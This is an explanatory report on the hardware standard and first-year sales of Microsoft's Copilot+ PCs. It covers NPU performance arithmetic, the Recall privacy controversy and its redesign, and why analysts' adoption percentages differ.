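# Copilot+ PC adoption from the 2024 launch to Microsoft's October 2026 figures

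## What a Copilot+ PC is and how its adoption is counted

A Copilot+ PC is a Windows 11 computer that meets a hardware standard Microsoft introduced in May 2024, mainly by having a unit on its main chip that can run AI models locally. In October 2026, Pavan Davuluri, Microsoft's executive vice president of Windows and devices, said these machines made up over 40% of the laptops being built for business, numbered tens of millions a year and ran more than two trillion local inferences a month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*). An inference is one run of a trained model, and a local or on-device inference happens on the user's own machine instead of in a data centre. How much we can learn from these figures about demand for local AI depends on what the hardware can do and which computers the percentage is based on.

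### What the NPU does

Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying an input by a stored number (a weight) and adding the product to a running total, over and over. The CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, can do this, but it also has to handle every other kind of task a program may require. *What is TOPS?*, an explainer from the retailer Micro Center, notes that the standard PC instruction set has thousands of instructions. A graphics chip, or GPU, has many more arithmetic units working in parallel because it has to compute millions of pixels at once. Programmers can also use it for AI work, though this takes extra power. The neural processing unit, or NPU, is more specialized than either. It is a part of the main chip that consists largely of multiply-accumulate units, which perform this multiplication and addition at low power.

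Phones had NPUs before PCs did. Microsoft's *NPU paves the way toward a more intelligent Windows* (2025) argues for bringing them to laptops partly to extend battery life, since the NPU can handle image creation or camera effects while the rest of the machine draws less power. That matters most for long-running background jobs, such as blurring the room behind a speaker during an hour-long video call.

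The advantage of an NPU is more its low power use than its speed. Microsoft's support page *Minimum system requirements* describes NPUs as faster than a CPU or a GPU at repetitive tasks, which is too strong as a general statement. A large separate graphics card does far more arithmetic per second than a laptop's NPU, though it uses many times the power. By June 2026, Microsoft was reportedly testing Copilot+ features on such cards (Morales, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly testing Copilot+ AI features with discrete GPUs*).

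### How makers arrive at a TOPS figure

Chip makers quote the speed of an NPU in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* (2024) sets out the calculation. A multiply-accumulate unit can do one multiplication and one addition in each tick of the chip's clock, which makes two operations, so:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-accumulate units × clock rate ÷ 10¹²

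A hypothetical NPU with 16,384 such units and a clock rate of 1.4 GHz, or 1.4 billion ticks a second, would have a calculated peak of 45.9 trillion operations a second, and its maker would sell it as a 46-TOPS part. At 1.2 GHz, the same NPU would reach 39.3 TOPS, just short of the 40 that Microsoft requires.

The result is a maximum, generally calculated from the chip's peak clock rate. An NPU reaches it only if every unit has numbers to multiply on every clock cycle. Makers usually count operations on 8-bit integers, but Qualcomm (2025) warns that the count generally rises a good deal at lower precision, so a chip rated on 4-bit numbers looks faster than it should next to one rated on 8-bit numbers. "Sparse" ratings also raise the figure, because they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Qualcomm quotes "dense" ratings, which assume that nothing is skipped. In *AI Hardware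 Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review of the field of AI chips, Patel and Singh (2026) advise reading vendors' TOPS figures as rough classes of capability, because vendors measure them under differing conditions.

### Why a language model runs at the speed of memory

For a language model there is a second ceiling, usually a much lower one. Such a model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and it works in two stages. First it reads the whole prompt at once. Each weight that the chip fetches from memory then serves for every token of the prompt, the arithmetic units stay busy, and more TOPS do shorten the wait. After that the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token the chip has to fetch all the weights again, and it uses each of them once. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory can deliver in a second, now sets the pace while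 the arithmetic units stand mostly idle. Patel and Singh express the limit as a simple division:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

Qualcomm's datasheet for the Snapdragon X Plus, one of the first chips in Copilot+ PCs, lists a 45 TOPS NPU and memory that makes 8,448 million transfers a second. At 16 bytes per transfer, the memory can deliver about 135 GB a second. A model with four billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 2 GB. If the chip reads all the weights from memory for each token, it can generate at most about 68 tokens a second.

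Generating those 68 tokens a second takes little arithmetic. The model needs two operations for each of its four billion weights, or 8 billion per token. That comes to about 0.54 trillion operations a second, little more than 1% of the NPU's peak. A 90-TOPS NPU with the same memory would generate text no faster, whereas storing the weights at eight bits would double the model's size to 4 GB and halve its top speed. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less memory, can therefore speed up text generation on a laptop more than a faster NPU can. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of data-centre chips, also puts the utilisation of their arithmetic units at 1% or less when they generate text for few users at once.

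The TOPS rating matters when the model is processing the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs roughly 8 trillion operations with the same model, which takes at least 0.18 seconds on a 45-TOPS NPU and at least 0.8 seconds on a 10-TOPS one. Image and camera features also depend more on arithmetic speed than text generation does, because they apply the same weights across a whole picture.

Actual writing speeds fall below the ceiling, and how far below depends heavily on software. As an answer grows, the chip must also re-read stored results for all the earlier tokens. *FastTPS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the chip maker AMD cut memory traffic on a Ryzen AI 300 NPU by merging steps of the computation, so that intermediate results no longer travelled out to memory and back. This made text generation six times as fast without changing the NPU's TOPS rating.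 With Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the NPU used 93% of the peak memory bandwidth.

An NPU may also have a worse connection to memory than the CPU and GPU on the same chip. In tests on a Xiaomi 15 phone, *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) found that the CPU and GPU could read main memory 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as the NPU by its ordinary route. A second route, which first copies data into a small memory beside the NPU, required much more complex programming. PC chips may differ from this phone chip, but Patel and Singh report that much on-device language-model work still runs on the CPU or GPU because the software tools for NPUs are less mature. A person can therefore run a language model on a Copilot+ PC every day without using its NPU.

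### What Microsoft requires

Besides arithmetic speed, Microsoft sets minimums for memory and storage on the support page. A Copilot+ PC must also meet the requirements for Windows 11 itself, which Microsoft lists in *Find Windows 11 specs, features, and computer requirements*.

| | Any Windows 11 PC | Copilot+ PC |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 GHz, two cores | A chip on Microsoft's approved list, with an NPU of 40 TOPS or more |
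| Memory | 4 GB | 16 GB, of the DDR5 or LPDDR5 type |
| Storage | 64 GB | 256 GB, on a solid-state drive or UFS flash storage |

The 40 TOPS have to come from the NPU, so a strong graphics card does not make up for a weak NPU. Few chips qualified in 2025. Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI PCs now need faster chips* lists AMD's Ryzen AI 300 series, Intel's Core Ultra 200V series and Qualcomm's Snapdragon X series. A laptop with a qualifying NPU but only 8 GB of memory falls short of Microsoft's memory minimum and is not a Copilot+ PC. The extra memory is useful because a local model's weights share memory with the browser and everything else the user has open. Windows 11 can run with 4 GB, but a 2 GB model would take half of that.

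Copilot+ PCs have a set of Windows features that other PCs lack. File search accepts a description in place of an exact file name, Click to Do offers actions on text or images on the screen, and Live Captions can translate speech in a video into English from more than 40 languages. *Evolving Windows* (Kinnestrand, 2025), a Microsoft blog post for IT departments, also lists writing assistance and summaries of long emails in Outlook that work offline on these machines. Some of the features do not run entirely on the device. Paint's image generator, for instance, needs an internet connection to reach cloud services that check for responsible use.

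Copilot+ PCs are easily confused with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which works over the internet on an ordinary Windows 11 PC. As Digital Trends explains, the Copilot app does not need Copilot+ hardware, so figures for Copilot's users do not measure how many people have a Copilot+ PC.

### The wider class of AI-capable PCs

Market analysts often count a broader category than Copilot+ PCs. Canalys, a research firm that is now part of Omdia, defines an AI-capable PC as any desktop or notebook with a dedicated chipset or block for AI work, with no minimum speed or memory. This includes Apple's Macs, which can never be Copilot+ PCs, and Windows machines whose NPUs fall short of 40 TOPS. An NPU of 10 TOPS is still enough for the basic Windows camera effects, including background blur and automatic framing.

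A figure for AI-capable PCs is therefore an upper limit for Copilot+ PCs, and often well above the actual number. Canalys counted 15.4 million AI-capable PCs shipped in the last quarter of 2024, or 23% of all PCs shipped. Among Windows PCs alone, the share was 15%. The difference is due to Apple, which had about a tenth of the whole PC market but 45% of the AI-capable part. Those shares imply that nearly every Mac it shipped was counted as AI-capable. The 15% also includes Windows PCs that don't meet Microsoft's requirements for a Copilot+ PC.

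The Copilot+ label has also become a less reliable guide to which PCs qualify. Morales (2026) reported in *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years* that Microsoft's new laptops of September 2026 met the requirements but did not carry the Copilot+ name.

### Shipments, sales and machines in use

A Copilot+ PC can be counted when it ships, when it is sold or while it is in use. Shipments are the machines that makers send to distributors, shops or customers in a period, whether or not a user has bought them yet. Sell-through is the number that final customers buy. Shipments exceed sell-through when distributors and shops build up stock, for example ahead of a price rise, and the gap closes as they sell that stock. The installed base is all the machines of a kind in use at one time. It changes slowly because people keep a PC for years.

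A share is any of these numbers divided by a larger total, and the choice of total can affect the share more than sales do. For example, in a hypothetical country, people and organisations use 50 million PCs. In the first year of Copilot+ PCs, makers ship 10 million PCs there, including 7 million laptops. Of those laptops, 3 million are commercial, meaning they go to businesses or public bodies. The shipments include 1.2 million Copilot+ PCs, all of them commercial laptops. By the end of the year, customers have bought and started using 1 million of these, and the other 200,000 are still in warehouses.

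| Measure | Copilot+ PCs | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial laptops shipped | 1.2 million | 3 million | 40% |
| All laptops shipped | 1.2 million | 7 million | 17% |
| All PCs shipped | 1.2 million | 10 million | 12% |
| All PCs in use at the end of the year | 1 million | 50 million | 2% |

All four percentages are correct. A maker of Copilot+ PCs would naturally quote the first. A software company deciding whether to write a program that needs a 40-TOPS NPU would care about the last, since 49 of every 50 computers in the country could not run it. Even if makers kept shipping 1.2 million a year, customers bought them all and nobody retired one, Copilot+ PCs would make up only a little under 10% of the machines in use after four years, while their share of commercial laptops stayed at 40%.

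None of these measures shows why people bought the machines. Suppose a company in that country replaces 1,000 worn-out laptops with its usual model, which now has a 45-TOPS NPU and 16 GB of memory. Shipments, sell-through and the installed base of Copilot+ PCs each rise by 1,000, even if no employee ever opens a feature that uses the NPU.

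## The May 2024 launch and the delay of Recall

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of consumer marketing, Yusuf Mehdi, presented the first Copilot+ PCs on 20 May 2024. The company published the transcript as *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Customers could order the machines that day, and sales began on 18 June. Acer, ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Samsung had models ready, as did Microsoft under its Surface brand. Prices started at $999, which Mehdi said was up to $200 less than an equivalent MacBook.

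Some of these machines were for businesses from the start. Microsoft's launch post, also titled *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), lists Lenovo's ThinkPad T14s and two Dell Latitude laptops beside the consumer models and advises IT departments to begin testing.

Mehdi's only sales forecast was that people would buy more than 50 million "AI PCs" in the next 12 months. This referred to the wider class of AI-capable PCs, because he gave the number after describing the previous generation of Windows PCs, whose NPUs reached up to 10 TOPS, and before turning to what he called the next generation, the Copilot+ PCs. Neither the speeches nor the launch post gave a target for Copilot+ PCs alone, so there is no official forecast against which to judge their later sales.

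### The comparison with Apple's laptops

Microsoft compared the new laptops mainly with the 15-inch MacBook Air with Apple's M3 chip. Mehdi called them 58% faster. Later in the event, Pavan Davuluri, who led Windows engineering, said they were up to 23% faster at peak and up to 58% faster under a sustained load.

The 58% comes from Cinebench 2024, a benchmark that renders a 3D scene on all of a processor's cores. Microsoft ran it on Qualcomm chips with 10 and 12 cores and on an Apple chip with eight. The MacBook Air also has no fan, so it slows down during long jobs to avoid overheating. Someone who exports video all afternoon would notice the difference. Opening a web page or a document depends more on the speed of a single core, which the test did not measure.

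Microsoft claimed a battery life of up to 22 hours for local video playback or up to 15 hours for web browsing. It said the video figure was up to 20% better than the MacBook Air's. For web browsing, which is closer to a normal working day, it gave no percentage and showed only a sped-up demonstration. All these results come from Microsoft's own tests, some of them on pre-release software.

The claims about AI speed have a weaker basis. Microsoft said that Copilot+ PCs were up to 20 times as powerful and up to 100 times as efficient at AI work, and Davuluri told the audience that the comparison was with traditional PCs of a few years earlier. But the footnote on efficiency describes a test against a PC with an Nvidia 4080 graphics chip, in which a small language model repeatedly read a 512-token prompt. An NPU's arithmetic speed matters most when the model is reading a prompt, so the result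 is little guide to the energy needed to write a long answer. The footnote to the "20 times" claim describes statistics on app usage and mentions no speed test.

### Why the first machines ran on Arm chips

All the first Copilot+ PCs used Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite or X Plus, largely because of Microsoft's hardware standard. Qualcomm's NPU offered 45 TOPS, well above the roughly 10 that Mehdi gave for earlier Windows PCs, and Intel and AMD had not yet released chips that qualified. Davuluri said Microsoft had also worked with Qualcomm on the chip and rebuilt parts of Windows 11 for it.

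Snapdragon chips use the Arm instruction set, as phone chips do. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. For decades, developers had written nearly all Windows programs for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD chips, and an Arm chip cannot run x86 commands directly. Either the developer has to produce a second, "native" version of the program for Arm, or Windows has to run the x86 version through an emulator, which translates the program's commands into Arm ones. Microsoft introduced a new emulator, Prism, with the Copilot+ PCs. Translation takes some processor time, which uses some battery charge.

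Microsoft estimated that people spent 87% of their app time in programs that had a native Arm version. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about an hour in emulated programs. The estimate comes from laptops without a separate graphics chip in seven rich countries, and it leaves out games. Counting minutes also gives almost no weight to a program that someone needs but opens only once a month, such as an old accounting package. Prism does not emulate drivers, the low-level software that operates printers and other equipment, so an older scanner could stop working until its maker supplied an Arm driver. Some well-known programs were also missing. Adobe had Photoshop and Lightroom ready on launch day, but Illustrator and Premiere Pro were still to come.

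In exchange, buyers could expect all-day battery life. Microsoft credited this mainly to Qualcomm's power-efficient processor cores. The NPU has little effect on how long a laptop can play video. People who chose one of these laptops for its battery life still count as Copilot+ PC buyers, even if they had no interest in local AI.

### The features that needed the NPU

Microsoft reserved several Windows features for the new machines:

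| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| Recall | Finds things the user has seen on the screen before, from a description |
| Cocreator in Paint | Turns a rough drawing and a text prompt into a finished picture |
| Restyle Image in Photos | Redraws a photo, or just its background, in another style |
| Image Creator in Photos | Generates a picture from a text prompt |
| Live Captions with translation | Shows English subtitles for any speech played on the PC, even offline |
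| New Windows Studio Effects | Brighten a face in a dark room, apply artistic filters, and help a speaker who is reading from the screen keep eye contact |

Cocreator needs a lot of arithmetic because it starts with a random image and refines it in steps until it fits both the prompt and the user's brush strokes. Five models run together on the NPU so that the picture can change with each new stroke. A slider sets how far the result can differ from the original drawing.

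Other companies also adapted their programs. In Microsoft's demonstration, the video editor CapCut separated five dancers from their background three times as fast as on an older Surface Pro, using 67% of the NPU. The presenter noted that this job would normally run on the CPU and GPU. The NPU therefore made the feature faster and left the CPU and GPU free for other work, but the feature could work without an NPU.

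That was partly true of Microsoft's own features too. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, wrote in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that he had got Recall working before the launch on a computer with no NPU. Allan (2026) reports in *Microsoft might be trimming AI excesses, but make no mistake* that the features Microsoft was testing on graphics cards in 2026 don't need one either. An NPU could run these features on less power, but limiting them to Copilot+ PCs was at least in part a business decision.

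### How Recall works

Recall was the first new feature that Mehdi showed, and he said it would only be possible on these PCs. A colleague, Carolina Hernandez, searched for a blue pantsuit with sequined lace, and Recall found a chat from about three weeks earlier in which her family had discussed it. She then described a chart with purple writing, and Recall opened the presentation at the right slide.

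Recall relies on pictures of the screen, which Microsoft calls snapshots, that Windows takes every few seconds. Text-recognition software on the PC reads the words in each snapshot and stores them in a database. AI models also convert the text and images into vectors, lists of numbers that are close to each other when the text or images have similar meanings. These vectors form what Microsoft calls a semantic index. When the user types a description, Recall converts it into a vector too and looks for the closest matches, so a search for a blue dress can find one that a shop describes as "peacock".

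NPUs are well suited to this kind of steady background work. Davuluri said the new ones drew only a few watts even at full load.

Recall can find a web page or chat message that the user never saved. This also made it a privacy problem, because it kept a record of things people had not chosen to keep.

### The objections and Microsoft's answers

The British and Irish data protection regulators both asked Microsoft for information within two days, as Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*. One issue was consent. Recall would save snapshots unless the user turned it off in its settings during set-up, and European regulators have generally held that opting someone in automatically does not count as consent. Microsoft answered that users could opt in or out from the start. It changed the default on 7 June, when Davuluri announced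 in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on.

Beaumont showed that malware could read Recall's database while the user was signed in. Microsoft had said that an attacker would need to get hold of the PC, unlock it and sign in. The database was an ordinary file in the user's folder, with everything in plain text. The disk was encrypted, but Windows decrypts files for whoever is signed in and for any program running under their account, so the encryption protected the data only if the laptop was stolen, not if it was in use and infected with malware.

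Beaumont tested this with an infostealer, a common type of malware that steals passwords. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then his Recall data had already been stolen. Several days of text took up about 90 kilobytes, so months of it would fit into a few megabytes and take seconds to copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that automated the extraction. It could copy everything in Recall's main database, according to Rigby's summary of a Wired report, *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows' New Recall*.

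Beaumont argued that Recall greatly increases what a thief can take at once, even though malware can already do great harm without it. Stolen passwords give a thief access to accounts from then on, but a copy of the Recall database also gives him what the victim read months ago, including other people's messages and customer records. His argument seems right, and Microsoft soon acted on it. The 7 June changes included encrypting the search index and decrypting snapshots only after the user had signed in with Windows Hello, the Windows login system that uses a face, fingerprint or PIN.

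Besides the malware risk, Beaumont could also open the database from another user account on the same PC, and privacy experts worried about violent partners who share a computer with their victims. Microsoft responded by requiring users to confirm their presence through Windows Hello before opening or searching the timeline. This keeps out someone who finds the PC unlocked, but it gives less protection against a partner who can force the victim to sign in.

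Microsoft also warned in its original guidance that Recall would not hide passwords or account numbers shown on screen. In September 2024 the company added a filter, on by default, to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the snapshots. Microsoft says only that the filter "helps reduce" the amount of such data in them.

Microsoft only partly addressed the problem of deleted messages. Beaumont found that messages stayed in Recall after the user deleted them, including self-deleting messages. Microsoft pointed to controls that let users exclude an app, delete everything Recall had saved from it, or limit how long snapshots are kept. Only the person using the Copilot+ PC has these controls, so someone who sends that person a disappearing message cannot control whether Recall keeps a copy.

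Outside testers might have caught much of this before the launch. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an independent analyst firm, says Recall had little or no external testing because Microsoft wanted a surprise for the launch event.

### The delay and the redesign

Microsoft planned to have the changes of 7 June ready when sales began on 18 June. On 13 June, it dropped that plan and said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, "in the coming weeks". In August, Microsoft (2024) said they would get the preview in October, and it later postponed the release to December. Insiders with Snapdragon machines received it on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), and those with AMD and Intel machines received it on 6 December.

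During the delay, Microsoft rebuilt how Recall stores data, and in September 2024 it described the new design in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture on Windows 11 Copilot+ PCs*. The central change is a "secure enclave", a part of memory that other programs, administrators and even the core of Windows cannot access. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, enforces this separation. Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key, and the keys work only inside the enclave.

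Users sign in with Windows Hello to search. The enclave then decrypts the necessary data, runs the search and passes only the results to the Recall window. Access expires after a time, and limits on the number of requests are meant to stop malware from copying the whole collection. Users must first register a face or fingerprint, but they can later use a PIN if the sensor breaks. They can also remove Recall from Windows altogether.

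David Weston, a Microsoft vice president responsible for security, told SecurityWeek that the company had never built anything so significant for the PC (*Controversial Windows Recall AI Search Tool Returns With Proof-of-Presence Encryption, Data Isolation*). Microsoft's own specialists spent months trying to break Recall's design, and this time the company also hired an outside firm to test it.

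On 25 April 2025, just over ten months after the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale, Microsoft made Recall generally available on them, still labeled "preview". Europe was to follow later that year. In *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), the company said that Recall could cut the time it takes to find a PowerPoint presentation by up to 70%. That figure came from a test Microsoft commissioned, which compared Recall with searching by hand on a Windows 10 PC.

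### Criticism after the release

Shortly before the redesigned Recall was released, the University of Pennsylvania's security office strongly urged its administrators to disable it, citing "unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems (GeekWire, 2026, *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security*). Microsoft lets an organisation's IT department block snapshots on the PCs it manages, but does not let it turn them on for an employee.

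In March 2026, Hagenah reported a new way to extract Recall's data. His tool attacks the program that displays Recall's timeline, which runs outside the enclave. After the user signs in, the tool inserts its own code into that program and requests the data through the normal channels, once the enclave has decrypted it. This requires no administrator rights, as iTnews explains in *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Hagenah found no fault with the encryption and called the enclave "rock solid".

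Microsoft reviewed the report for about a month and concluded that the behaviour was within Recall's documented design. The 2024 description partly supports this conclusion, since it states that the display program is outside the enclave and that Recall has to release whatever the user asks for. But it also says that the time limit on access restricts malware from "riding along" with a user's sign-in, and PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reports Hagenah's view that his tool does exactly this. The redesign encrypts the stored files and keeps out other users of the PC. Malware already running in the owner's name remains a danger, as it was in Beaumont's test, though it now has to wait for the owner to sign in before it can copy everything. Even without a sign-in, Hagenah could extract screenshots and read some metadata, iTnews reports.

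Microsoft may have lost confidence in Recall. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said the company considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea. By October, Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, an app that stores only what the user chooses to save and does not record the screen automatically (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*).

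### Did Recall's troubles slow sales?

There is no good evidence that the Recall affair put people off buying Copilot+ PCs. Windows Central wrote in September 2026 that the affair had tarnished the launch, a judgement that Slashdot quoted in *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026). This is plausible, but it is a journalist's opinion. Neither Microsoft nor its critics have supported their accounts of Recall with a survey of people who decided against a Copilot+ PC because of it, or with sales figures that isolate its effect.

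Such an effect would be hard to find in ordinary sales data. Buyers in the summer of 2024 who were uneasy about Recall had other reasons to hesitate, especially doubts about whether their old programs would run well on an Arm chip. Recall's later release does not offer a clean comparison either, because by April 2025 Copilot+ PCs were also available with Intel and AMD chips, and some Copilot+ PCs cost as little as $599.

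The delay shows that Copilot+ PCs could sell without Recall. Microsoft says they made up 15% of premium-priced laptops sold in the United States in the last quarter of 2024, when only Windows Insiders could use Recall. Some buyers may have been counting on getting it later, but the others must have wanted the laptop for something else.

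## Sales in the first year, mid-2024 to mid-2025

Microsoft's 15% is well above the shares independent analysts published for Copilot+ PCs in their first year, most of which were between 1% and 10%. The figures can all be right, because each analyst divided a different count by a different total. Together, they suggest that makers shipped around a million Copilot+ PCs a quarter, out of more than 60 million PCs worldwide.

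### The first full quarter

Copilot+ PCs initially made up a very small share of notebook sales. In July 2024, the retail sales tracker Circana (2024) classed 8% of the notebooks bought so far that year as AI PCs, mostly because of their graphics chips. Only 2% of those AI PCs, or about one in 600 of all notebooks bought, had an NPU of 40 TOPS or more.

The third quarter of 2024 was the first full quarter of Copilot+ PC sales. Canalys said that PCs with Snapdragon X chips made up less than 1.5% of the Windows market in that quarter, and TechRadar's *Only about 720,000 Qualcomm Snapdragon X laptops sold since launch* put the number at under 720,000. Shipments were about 180% higher than in the second quarter, so makers had shipped at most about 260,000 by the end of June, less than two weeks after sales began, and fewer than a million by the end of September. Microsoft shipped the most, having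 moved most of its Surface line to the new chips. Dell came second, followed by HP, Lenovo, Acer and Asus with similar volumes.

The TechRadar headline gives 720,000 as the total since launch, but an editor's note explains that the figure covers only the third quarter. The article also puts Snapdragon machines at under 0.8% of all PCs, a share that other outlets repeated. That would require total shipments of more than 90 million PCs in the quarter. IDC (2024), another research firm, counted 68.8 million, so the share was at most a little over 1%.

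AI-capable PCs as a whole sold much better. Canalys counted 13.3 million in the quarter, 20% of all PCs. About seven million of them (53%) ran Windows, and at most a tenth of those were Snapdragon models.

Most of the rest had NPUs too slow for Microsoft's standard. Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, found that about 36% of laptop processors sold that quarter had an NPU. Most of these were older Intel and AMD designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Copilot PCs represent only a tiny fraction of laptop sales*. Laptops with a fast enough NPU from any of the three chip makers accounted for less than 10% of shipments. Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, warned that even this figure was highly uncertain because the products were so new. Because it is only a loose upper limit, it doesn't conflict with Canalys's count.

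According to heise online's *CPU market shares*, Mercury also estimated that about 10.3% of PCs had an Arm processor, but almost all of them were Macs. Qualcomm's laptops hardly affected the total.

### What the AMD and Intel models changed

Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs with AMD and Intel chips on 3 September 2024. AMD's Ryzen AI 300 and Intel's Core Ultra 200V (Lunar Lake) reached the market in the third quarter. McCarron said in CRN's *AMD Nears A Quarter Of x86 CPU Market Share* that the chips shipped only in small numbers at first.

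The early AMD and Intel models had the hardware of a Copilot+ PC without its exclusive features. In November, Canalys wrote that AMD and Intel were still waiting for Microsoft to support those features on their chips. The features were in testing on AMD and Intel machines by the end of the year, according to Windows Central's *Bad news is the AI PC and AI smartphone 'supercycle'*. For several months, then, counting laptops with chips of 40 TOPS or more would have given a higher total than counting laptops with working Copilot+ features.

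Both new chips used the x86 instruction set, so they ran existing Windows programs and drivers without translation, and buyers didn't have to check compatibility. This mattered even to people whose programs would have worked on a Snapdragon laptop. Windows Central argues that many buyers stop considering a device when they hear "not all apps work."

Buyers could get the software compatibility of an Intel chip without giving up long battery life. Windows Central's reviewer found that an Intel-based ASUS Zenbook S 14 matched or beat the battery life of Snapdragon X Elite laptops in a synthetic benchmark. The result may not hold for a normal working day, but it weakened the main argument for accepting the limits of an Arm machine.

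The new chips also widened the price range of Copilot+ PCs. In early 2025, Canalys described Intel's qualifying laptops as premium machines that cost more than AMD's, while AMD covered both the premium and mid-range tiers. Qualcomm responded with a cheaper chip, the Snapdragon X, for laptops priced around $600, compared with a starting price of $999 for the first Copilot+ PCs.

From the last quarter of 2024 on, the number of Snapdragon machines is no longer a good estimate of the number of Copilot+ PCs.

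### Europe

CONTEXT, a London research firm, tracks sales through European distributors, the wholesalers that supply shops and IT resellers. Its data cover only part of the European market because they exclude laptops that makers sell directly to large companies. The data are useful because CONTEXT reported Copilot+ PCs separately from other AI-capable machines several times within a year.

It reported two shares. One is the proportion of notebooks that are AI-capable, and the other is the proportion of AI-capable notebooks that meet the Copilot+ standard. Multiplying them gives the share of all notebooks that were Copilot+ PCs:

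| Period | AI-capable, out of all notebooks | Copilot+, out of AI-capable notebooks | Copilot+, out of all notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 22% | 3% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2024 | 32% | 5% | 1.6% |
| July and August 2025 | 39–40% | 15% | about 6% |

Copilot+ PCs' share of notebooks sold by European distributors grew about ninefold in a year, from a very low base to about 6%. The 2024 figures come from IT Brief UK's *European PC market grows 3% in Q4 2024 with AI interest*, and the 2025 figures from CONTEXT's *AI PC Momentum Builds* (2025).

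CONTEXT's best-known figure falls between the last two rows. TechRadar's *AI PCs are here* reported that European distributors shipped 1.2 million AI-capable PCs in the second quarter of 2025, and that 9% of them were Copilot+ PCs. Ground News' *Enterprises slow to pick up on Copilot+ PCs* (2025) gives the same percentage and attributes it to a 28 July article in The Register. Nine percent of 1.2 million is 108,000 machines, but both numbers are rounded, so the true count could be from about 98,000 to 119,000.

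Availability seems to have driven much of the growth in AI-capable notebooks. Early in 2025, their share of European notebook sales rose 11 percentage points in one week, to 50%. ChannelWeb's *AI PCs surge to 50 per cent share of notebook sales* reports that CONTEXT's chief analyst, Antonio Talia, attributed the jump to a sudden increase in supply and saw no fundamental change in what customers wanted. He is surely right, because buyers' tastes do not change that much in a week. By the summer the share was back at about 40%.

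### Microsoft's holiday figure

On 29 January 2025, Nadella told investors that Copilot+ PCs had made up 15% of premium-priced laptops in the United States "this holiday", meaning the Christmas shopping season. The transcript published by Microsoft (2025) does not define "premium-priced", name a source for the data, give a number of machines or specify whether the total includes Apple's MacBooks. Including them would make the 15% more impressive, since Apple sells many expensive laptops.

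A week later, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, cited Circana data showing that Snapdragon X machines made up more than 10% of Windows laptops priced above $800 in US retail in December. Refinitiv's *Q1 2025 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2025) records him saying that consumers had received the chips better than the company expected. Microsoft's 15% is believable if its own price cutoff was near $800, because Snapdragon models would account for most of that share and AMD and Intel models for the rest.

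In July 2025 Qualcomm reported a share of about 9% of Windows laptops above $600 in the United States and the top five European countries (MarketBeat's *QUALCOMM Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*). This doesn't show that its share had fallen since December, because the December figure used a higher price cutoff and didn't include the five European countries.

### Why the figures do not contradict each other

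Worldwide, Copilot+ PCs made up 2.3% of Windows PCs and 1.9% of all PCs in the first quarter of 2025, according to IDC figures reported in Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose*. In a market of 60 to 70 million PCs a quarter, 1.9% is about 1.1 to 1.3 million machines. Some of them may have gone into stock, because makers were rushing to deliver PCs before new US tariffs took effect, as IDC (2025) noted in April. The rush would have distorted the share only if it affected Copilot+ PCs differently from other models.

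The research firm Futurum reported in *Global Q4 2024 Data Signals Strong AI PC Adoption but Measured Enthusiasm* (2025) that models with NPUs below 40 TOPS brought in more than 90% of AI PC revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Copilot+ PCs cost more than most, so their share of units sold was probably smaller than their share of revenue.

| Source | Where and when | What it counted | Out of | Share |
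|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canalys, in TechRadar | World, third quarter of 2024 | PCs with Snapdragon X chips | Windows PCs shipped | Under 1.5% |
| CONTEXT, in IT Brief UK | Europe, fourth quarter of 2024 | Copilot+ notebooks | AI-capable notebooks sold through distributors | 5% |
| Futurum | World, fourth quarter of 2024 | Revenue from PCs of 40 TOPS or more | Revenue from all AI PCs | Under 10% |
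| Microsoft | United States, holidays of 2024 | Copilot+ laptops | Premium-priced laptops | 15% |
| IDC, in Engadget | World, first quarter of 2025 | Copilot+ PCs | All PCs | 1.9% |
| CONTEXT, in TechRadar | Europe, second quarter of 2025 | Copilot+ PCs | AI-capable PCs shipped by distributors | 9% |

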